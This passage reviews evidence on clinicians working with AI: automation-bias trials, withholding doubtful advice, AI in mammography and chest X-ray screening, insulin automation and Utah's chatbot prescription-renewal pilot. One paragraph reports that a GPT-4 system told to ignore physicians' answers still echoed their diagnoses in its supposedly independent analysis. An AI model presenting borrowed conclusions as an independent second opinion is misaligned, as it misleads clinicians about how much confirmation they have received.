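Pre-filled answers can cause both forms of automation bias. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 medical graduates and senior medical students to mark the clinical terms in hospital notes and match each to one of more than 400,000 standard labels. For some participants, software had already labeled the common terms.

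When a pre-filled label was wrong, the median participant accepted it unchanged 17% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear relation to how well people had done the task before. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten participants accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance.

The pre-filled labels also led participants to mark fewer of the harder terms that the software had left unlabeled. The median was 58%, compared with 74% for those who started from a blank note. Participants did not notice the difference. One wrote of double-checking for parts that the software had missed, but the share of these terms that person marked had fallen from 63% to 37%.

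Labeling notes is less serious than treating patients, and the exact figures are unreliable because only three people worked without pre-filled labels. Correct labels also saved little time, cutting the median from seven seconds to five, while wrong ones added about five seconds on average compared with labeling from scratch.

### Trials with language models

In the first well-known randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnoses. Physicians with access scored a median of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group. The physicians with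 access therefore mostly failed to benefit from answers better than their own.

This may have been because they didn't know how to use a chatbot well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore set up GPT-4 to analyse the case separately, compare its answer with the physician's, list where they disagreed and criticise both. The trial's 70 physicians worked on the same cases as in the earlier trial. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians.

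Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement. The design may well have helped, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The new trial would have needed a group using an ordinary chatbot to separate the two explanations.

The problem persisted with a stronger model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on questions that generalists had sent to specialists. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below leading models working alone. When they used the chatbot, they exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it, and they often left out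 appropriate recommendations it had made.

If the physicians had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot. So the physicians and the chatbot had different strengths, and the physicians used only some of the chatbot's strengths. But the scoring penalised harmful actions and not expensive ones, which makes longer plans look better than they might in a clinic.

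### Where one pair lost its accuracy

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to apply the formula. They asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a language model called CORA, with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 answers.

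| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first (521) | 467 of 473 stayed right | 31 of 48 stayed right |
| Physician wrong at first (215) | 110 of 171 became right | None of 44 became right |

CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians would have done better by copying its answers. They ended up with the right answer in 577 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (*r* = 0.90) and in 31 of the 92 where it was wrong (*w* = 0.34). Because they got 67 cases wrong that CORA got right, they would have needed to correct more than 67 of its 92 errors to beat it.

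The physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA disagreed with them, but they kept 61 wrong answers when CORA had the right one, so automation bias accounts for the smaller share of these errors. Warning physicians not to trust CORA could therefore have made the results worse, unless the warning helped them recognize when CORA was wrong.

### Withholding doubtful advice

One way to prevent automation bias is selective prediction, which means hiding advice that is probably wrong. Gitau (2026) argues for it in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, using the example of a program that is 52% sure that a bone marrow cell is a plasma cell, a classification that matters for diagnosing a blood cancer. Reporting only "plasma cell" would hide the program's uncertainty, whereas abstaining would alert an expert to examine the cell.

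Researchers have mostly tested selective prediction in simulations, which assume that a doctor who gets no advice decides as if there were no machine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians, who read cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

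Every clinician first handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only some. In the second group, the AI replaced its wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions that the AI withheld or would have withheld.

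| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no AI. This comparison is a better measure of the harm from wrong advice than the drops in the mammography experiment. Withholding the advice recovered some of the lost accuracy, eliminating almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment.

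Suppose the program reports that the woman is unlikely to have heart failure or COPD but gives no prediction for pneumonia. The doctor may take the missing prediction as a sign that she doesn't have pneumonia either. The clinicians in the study had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction was not a sign that the condition was absent, but the missing predictions seem to have influenced them anyway. Or the conditions with a prediction may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by only 2 among those who had. Practice may help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

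The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from the baseline. But the researchers also gave the program an unrealistic advantage by using the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real program can only hide its low-confidence predictions, so its high-confidence mistakes would still reach the doctor. For a condition like pneumonia, where a missed treatment is often worse than a needless one, a hospital should not assume that withholding advice is the safe option.

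### Explanations and sources

A doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation should find it easier to spot a bad one, though the evidence for this is mixed. American regulators of decision support rely on this idea when they consider whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis alone added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

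But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, the top item was right in 65%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, though this excluded many of the cases where the advice mattered most.

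The ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. In those cases, radiologists who saw the list gave its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw only a diagnosis. In this experiment, the ranked list seems to have made radiologists less likely to think for themselves, although some designers hope a list of options will have the opposite effect.

Two other experiments tested whether explanations protect doctors from biased advice. In one from 2023, highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI did not eliminate the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In the other, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, although the estimates were very imprecise.

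Cited sources can also mislead clinicians. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the passages CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 77% of cases where the passages seemed to support the answer and 34% where they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without containing the fact needed to confirm it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of these questions may have been harder.

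### Making the doctor answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, as the cardiologists did when they corrected outlines of the heart, so it seems sensible to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Doraiswamy and Benioff report that a team at Duke University recommended this order for a tool that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. The tool helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms.

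The trial by Everett and colleagues compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before or after they made their own assessment, and found no clear overall difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. This is probably because the AI was usually right, so its influence usually helped. The trial did not test which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

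Physicians also influenced the AI. When physicians entered their own answers first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The system had instructions to ignore the physician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern. A doctor who types "pneumonia?" and reads back "pneumonia" may become more confident without having received an independent second opinion. Designers can avoid this by having the program record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

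Answering before seeing the machine's recommendation also gives doctors weak protection against wrong advice. The physicians who used CORA always answered first, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 answers that they got right and CORA got wrong.

### Warning about a particular answer

A more promising remedy is to tell the doctor which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Some physicians also saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw both additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence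 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Warnings do not always work. Levy and colleagues flagged some pre-filled labels as low-confidence, and participants largely ignored the flags. The flags weren't very informative, since 70% of the low-confidence labels were correct, compared with 90% of the others. The traffic light brought in outside opinions, which may have made it more useful.

Its task may also have been easy, because other models can probably spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. Somewhat encouragingly, though, Wu and colleagues found in the NOHARM study that teams of models from different companies did better than a single company's models reviewing their own work, which suggests that models from different companies make somewhat different errors.

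### When the pair does better than both

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI was better alone and gain accuracy when the person was. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content such as text.

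The medical trials fit this pattern. Clinicians usually do better with AI advice than without it, but none of the language model trials described here showed physicians clearly outperforming the model they were using. According to the formula, outperforming the model becomes even harder as models become more accurate.

Clinicians and machines could in principle do better together. In the dermatology study, the physician, CORA or both were right at first in 692 of 736 cases (94%), so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have beaten both by a wide margin. To come close to that accuracy, the clinician and the machine must make different mistakes, and the clinician must have some way to recognise the machine's.

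Doctors are most likely to reject a wrong recommendation when they have information that the machine lacks. A doctor who has last year's film, or has heard from the woman that she takes nitrofurantoin, has a reason to reject the Adviser's antibiotic. Trials with written cases largely remove this advantage because they give the doctor and the machine the same information. They may therefore underestimate what doctors can correct on a ward. These trials also remove the interruptions and time pressure that make doctors less likely to check.

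## Dividing cases between clinician and machine

A hospital can divide cases so that the machine handles some patients and clinicians handle the others, instead of having a clinician review the machine's advice on every case. Most of the evidence comes from screening, which tests people who have no symptoms. Almost everyone screened is healthy, so clinicians spend most of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong.

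| Arrangement | What the machine does | Cases that no clinician reads | If the machine misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the queue | Moves suspicious scans to the front | None | The patient waits longer |
| Varying the number of readers | Sends low-risk scans to one reader and high-risk scans to two | None | One reader may still find it |
| Replacing a reader | Acts as one of two readers | None | The other reader may still find it |
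| Clearing normal cases | Reports some scans as normal | The cleared cases | Nobody looks again until the next screening or the first symptoms |
| Giving the result | Tells every patient the result and refers the positives | All the negatives | The same |

### Alerts that reorder the queue

A triage program like BriefCase can save at most the time a scan would have spent waiting. In a study of almost 10,000 head scans published in 2024, Cody Savage and colleagues found that alerts for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or shorten the time to a report. In 2021, Thomas O'Neill's team reported that flags alone made no difference, but that automatically moving flagged scans to the top of the list shortened the wait.

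Alerts seem more useful when they reach the people who will treat the patient. In a 2023 trial, four stroke centres around Houston introduced, in random order, software that looks for a blocked artery in the brain and alerts the stroke team by phone. Among 243 patients, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival when the software was in use. That time matters because brain tissue dies by the minute during a stroke, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

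### Clearing 6,000 people

Removing cases from the queue saves more work than reordering them, but it can also cause some diagnoses to be missed. Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. A reader working alone finds 85% of the cancers, or 51. If a machine first clears 6,000 people as normal, two of whom have cancer, the reader gets the other 4,000 people, 58 of whom have cancer. The reader then has to find 51 of the 58 (88%) to match the old total. A reader who still finds 85% would catch about 49.

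How hard it is to reach 88% depends on which two cancers the machine cleared. If both were too faint for the reader to catch, the reader already finds 51 of the remaining 58 and doesn't need to improve. If the reader would have caught both, the reader now finds 49 and has to find two more.

The new mix of cases may help, because 1.45% of them now involve cancer, up from 0.6%, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The reader could also spend two and a half times as long on each case, provided the hospital doesn't use the saved hours for something else.

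Other effects make the reader's job harder. The machine has removed the easy normal scans, so readers spend the day on difficult ones, which may be more tiring. The healthy people who remain also have more confusing scans, and a reader who knows this may recall more of them for further tests that turn out to be unnecessary. The net result of these effects cannot be calculated, so the arrangement needs testing with real readers.

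### The MASAI trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

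In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, and they turned on the program's marks around suspicious areas after reading the images themselves. For the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The program failed to score 368 examinations, which went to ordinary double reading. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination.

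The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, breast cancers found after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
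| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with practically no increase in false alarms. The number of meetings at which two radiologists discussed a difficult case hardly changed. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the researchers had set out to do, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

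The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next screening. Finding some of these early may spare women harsher treatment. Others may never have caused trouble, and diagnosing them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, harms women through needless treatment. Detecting either kind raises the sensitivity figure.

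The details are partly reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and each group had only three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most associated with overdiagnosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100.

The changed prevalence in the invented example was a deliberate part of MASAI's design. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores so that they would be slower to recall women at low risk and quicker to suspect cancer in women at high risk. The radiologists still used their own judgement and recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest group. Because they had the scores, the marks and a lighter workload together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. It also tested only one AI product with one make of X-ray machine,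 in a country where radiologists already recall few women.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. It followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists could choose between an AI viewer from the company Vara and their usual software. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

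The viewer labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list. Its safety net alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, and they then had to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Two radiologists still read every examination.

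After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at a similar recall rate. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, because radiologists could choose which software to use. Some read the mammograms labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for studying suspicious images. As a result, the group without AI contained more women who were likely to have cancer.

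Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to correct for this, using the AI's label and the pair of radiologists. They also tested their method on a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That is encouraging, but the interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so a sizeable bias could remain. An observational study can adjust only for measured differences, so the comparison could still be biased if radiologists chose their software partly by how worrying an image looked, beyond what a label of normal or not normal captures. Random assignment in MASAI largely removes this problem.

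PRAIM offers the best large-scale evidence of what might happen if nobody read the mammograms labelled normal. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 such mammograms, or about one in 5,800. The machine in the invented example missed one in 3,000. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if no radiologist had read these mammograms in the AI group, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than without AI. Recalls fell by 15% and readings by 57%.

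This calculation probably overstates the machine's performance. It subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found despite a normal label, but it omits any that they also missed, because the study did not yet have data on interval cancers. The label may also have caused radiologists to miss cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a normal label and 30 seconds on those with no label, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may reduce recalls through automation bias.

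### When AI replaces the second reader

Another way to save work is to keep one human reader for every patient and give the second reading to a machine. Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

When the two readers disagree, people have to decide between them, a step known as arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 50,000 women screened at two London centres. A program from Google, which employs some of the researchers, replaced the original second reader. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated the disputed cases, and their decisions did not affect any woman's care.

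The final decisions were about as accurate with AI as with two human readers. There were 46% fewer readings but 53% more arbitrations. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the total time fell by 40%.

Arbitration also removed most of what the AI had added. More than three years of follow-up showed which women later developed interval cancers. Before arbitration, the reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women who did, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators were often right to be sceptical, because in 36 of the 84 cancers where they overruled the AI and the location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so its correct recall was partly luck. But in 24, the arbitrators dismissed the AI's marks even though all of them were on the cancer.

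Evidence from live screening is still thin. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of ways to integrate AI, covers 13 studies and about a million examinations, but only two of the studies were randomised trials or prospective evaluations. The others simulated the AI's role using past screenings. A much larger live test began in England in November 2026. The EDITH trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026), writing in Chinese for Xinhua, reports that at least one radiologist will still read every image. The trial could therefore justify dropping the second reader for some women, but not both readers.

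In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian study that used stored images from 30,724 examinations to test having AI read first and pass only high-risk scans to a radiologist. This approach would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

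In 2022, a program called ChestLink received European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In a 2023 study, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested this kind of reporting on 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The program correctly cleared 120 films as normal and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

The safety record looks good, but the reduction in workload is small. Those 120 films were 28% of the normal ones and only 8% of the total, because most of these patients had something visibly wrong. Screening produces far more normal images that could be cleared. A less cautious setting would clear more films but miss more disease.

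In their original reports, the radiologists had overlooked many more of the abnormal films, about 28%, though a radiologist may deliberately leave out a harmless finding the patient's doctor already knows about. In a second Danish study, from 2024, the AI's mistakes were on average more serious than the radiologists'. Plesner's team suggested this was because radiologists know why the doctor ordered the film, while the program has only the image. Both studies used stored films, so they cannot show what happens to patients when no radiologist reads the film.

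### Eye screening in primary care

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, and many don't get them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, takes over the whole screening decision, so no clinician reads the photographs. A staff member photographs both eyes, and within minutes the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year.

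The FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, in 2018 on the basis of a study of 900 people at ten American primary care sites, led by the company's founder, Michael Abràmoff. The software produced a result for 96% of patients. Judged against expert graders who had better images, it correctly cleared 91% of patients without more than mild disease and detected 87% of those with it, missing about one in eight. Many patients would otherwise have no examination, so this miss rate is less worrying than it would be if the software replaced a specialist's examination.

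Later trials therefore measured whether patients got examined and treated. In a 2024 trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues, 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21 received either an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 young people with an abnormal AI result, 64% later saw a specialist.

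The first of these results is due as much to the camera as to the AI, since staff could photograph patients at the same appointment and send the images to a human grader. But a grader elsewhere usually cannot give the result before the patient goes home. A 2022 trial in Rwanda, using different software, tested the effect of getting the result sooner. Everyone had photographs taken, and the researchers randomly assigned 275 people who needed a referral to learn this immediately from the AI or some days later from a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 52% attended the specialist clinic, compared with 40% of the others. The speed helped, but screening only benefits patients who then receive treatment, and nearly half of those who heard immediately still did not attend the clinic.

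### The case for separate roles

In 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that radiology should divide work between doctors and AI much more clearly. They pointed to the disappointing record of doctors who work with AI advice. Radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings, an error Rajpurkar calls automation neglect in an interview with Radiology Today. If doctors and AI have separate jobs, doctors don't have to decide in each case whether to trust the AI.

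RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes Rajpurkar and Topol's three models. In the first, AI prepares the case, for instance by gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images and AI then drafts the report. The third divides cases rather than functions, so AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol prefer this third model, according to Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They expect hospitals to mix the models, and they want pilot studies and independent certification first. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest because he co-founded a radiology AI company (Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI and radiologists*).

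The argument for separating the roles of clinicians and machines is strong where most cases are normal and the machine rarely misses disease. But MASAI, the best trial of dividing cases, does not support strict separation. Its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks on the images they were reading, the kind of assistance that Rajpurkar and Topol distrust, and they found more cancers. The London study shows another limit, since a machine acting as an independent reader still produces disagreements that people have to resolve.

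The main difficulty is that the machine has to identify which cases it can handle. Simple rules cover the exceptions that designers foresee. In the London study, the AI did not handle women with breast implants or an unusual number of images. Together with scans that needed repeating, these made up 8.7% of the total. LumineticsCore rejects poor-quality photographs. Such rules don't catch a cancer that the program confidently gives a low score. A doctor may still notice this mistake when the program only gives advice, but nobody checks the case when the program clears it.

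Hospitals would also struggle to notice if the machine got worse, for example after they bought a new scanner. Suppose a radiologist rereads the scans of a random tenth of the 6,000 people cleared in the invented example. Those 600 people would include only 0.2 missed cancers on average, so the programme would have to screen about 50,000 people before the check was likely to include one, and the radiologist might overlook it. Counting interval cancers is more informative because it covers everyone, but these cancers can take two years or more to appear, and the machine keeps clearing people in the meantime.

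## Acting without a clinician's prior approval

Some machines treat patients without a clinician's prior approval, and a clinician reviews their actions only afterward, if at all. Implantable defibrillators and automated insulin pumps are already routine, while programs that adjust insulin through conversation or send prescriptions to a pharmacy are much newer. A program that clears a mammogram also acts without prior approval, since nobody then reads the image, but it does not treat anyone.

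### Closed loops in the heart and the pancreas

An implantable defibrillator is a small generator under the skin, usually with a wire into the heart. Surgeons first implanted one in a person in 1980. The device senses each heartbeat, works out whether the rhythm is dangerous, decides whether to treat it, and delivers rapid pacing or a shock. It therefore performs all four functions, and it works in a closed loop because it also senses the effect of its treatment. Waiting for a clinician's approval would defeat the device's purpose, because the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7% to 10% with every minute without a shock.

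A cardiologist still makes the important choices about a defibrillator's treatment, but makes them in advance for all future episodes. The main ones are the heart rate at which the device starts treatment and how long it waits first. In a 2012 trial with 1,500 patients, Arthur Moss and colleagues compared the usual settings, which treated rhythms of 170 beats a minute or more, with settings that treated only those of 200 or more. Over about 17 months, 20% of patients with the usual settings received treatment they did not need, compared with 4% of those with the higher threshold. Death rates were 6.6% and 3.2%. Defibrillators had been in use for decades by then, so a machine can treat patients too readily for a long time even while it saves lives.

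In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and a pump increases or reduces the insulin it delivers. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016, for type 1 diabetes. Most systems are only partly automated because users still have to enter information about meals.

Regulators could accept these machines because each has a narrow task. A defibrillator, for example, does not need a record of the patient's past hospital visits. Feedback is also fast. A needless shock hurts, and the device stores a recording that a cardiologist can check. A pump that gives too much insulin gets a new glucose reading within minutes and can stop. Finally, designers have specified what happens when the machine cannot work normally. A pump that loses contact with its sensor typically returns to a preset rate, and the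 patient can inject by hand. The fallback can also fail, as it did in 2024, when a faulty phone app drained the batteries of some Tandem pumps until they shut down. The company received more than 200 reports of injuries.

Later, in August 2024, the FDA cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 for adults with type 2 diabetes after a 13-week study of 305 people who already used insulin. Their average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over about three months, fell from 8.2% to 7.4%. They spent 66% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 45%, or about five more hours a day.

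The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention that people in studies get. A randomised trial published in 2025 tested a rival system from Tandem in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.3 points in a control group that received only a glucose sensor. If the same proportion held for Omnipod 5, about a third of its improvement would have happened without the algorithm.

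### Who does what in UpDoc

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, also adjusts insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. It has no pump, so patients must take the insulin themselves. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a phone app that talks with the patient, a separate program that computes the dose, and a web portal where the clinician sets up the treatment.

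| Part of the work | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Setting the plan: type of insulin, starting and maximum dose, adjustment rule, glucose target | The clinician, in advance |
| Information gathering | The patient measures and reports by voice, text or a linked meter, and the app records |
| Information analysis | A fixed algorithm, for example by averaging recent readings |
| Decision selection | The same algorithm, within the clinician's limits |
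| Action | The patient, who injects |

Suppose a clinician starts a man on 20 units of insulin a night, with a rule that adds two units whenever his morning glucose averages above 130 over three days, up to 40 units. He reports 150, 155 and 160, so the app tells him to take 22 units. The clinician approved the rule but not this increase, whereas the Adviser has to wait for a doctor each time.

The language software does not set the dose, so it cannot invent one, but it can still cause a wrong dose by recording a wrong number. If the man's readings are 120, 125 and 115, the average is 120 and the dose should stay the same. If the app records "115" as "150", the average becomes 132 and the algorithm adds two units, even though it applied its rule correctly. The clinician's maximum restricts how far such errors can add up, but two unneeded units are well within it.

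The FDA's summary for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency cleared UpDoc because it resembles d-Nav, an older insulin program with the same intended use, and because the company supplied software documentation and tests in which patients and clinicians used it safely. This is reasonable evidence that UpDoc computes what the clinician ordered, but it does not show whether using UpDoc for months improves patients' glucose control.

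In a Stanford trial published in 2023, Ashwin Nayak and colleagues randomly assigned 32 people with type 2 diabetes to adjust their insulin with a voice assistant or in the usual way. Those with the assistant took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose, while most of the others had not reached it when the trial ended after eight weeks. The trial was too small to show much about rare harms.

The clearance also includes a plan for future changes that the company can make without a new application, such as raising the maximum dose that clinicians can set or adding support for counting carbohydrates. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and data that arrive by a new route must exactly match manually entered values.

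### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, wants its software to send prescription renewals to pharmacies without a physician's prior approval. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant licensing authority to suspend specific rules for a limited trial. The parties signed an agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

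The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is signed despite its title, sets out how software renews prescriptions. The patient proves who they are and photographs the label on the old prescription. The software checks a national pharmacy database for anything more recent. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has side effects, and asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate the case to a physician if anything falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient or the pharmacist asks.

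The software cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Even with these limits, the original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners. The state has since removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

In the first phase, physicians review every renewal before it goes out. Under the original agreement, this phase covered the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must now review 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. If the groups match the nine classes on the original list, physicians would review 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250.

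Accounts of the second phase differ. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the pharmacy has received it, then switch to checking 5% to 10% a month. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and the law firm Dinsmore's summary, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, both describe a 10% sample in phase two. Physicians would then check about 100 of the first 1,000 renewals issued without their prior approval, instead of all of them.

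Each renewal names a physician as the prescriber, but under the agreement the state will not discipline that physician merely for being named on a renewal the software authorised. Patients keep their right to sue.

### The medical board's objection
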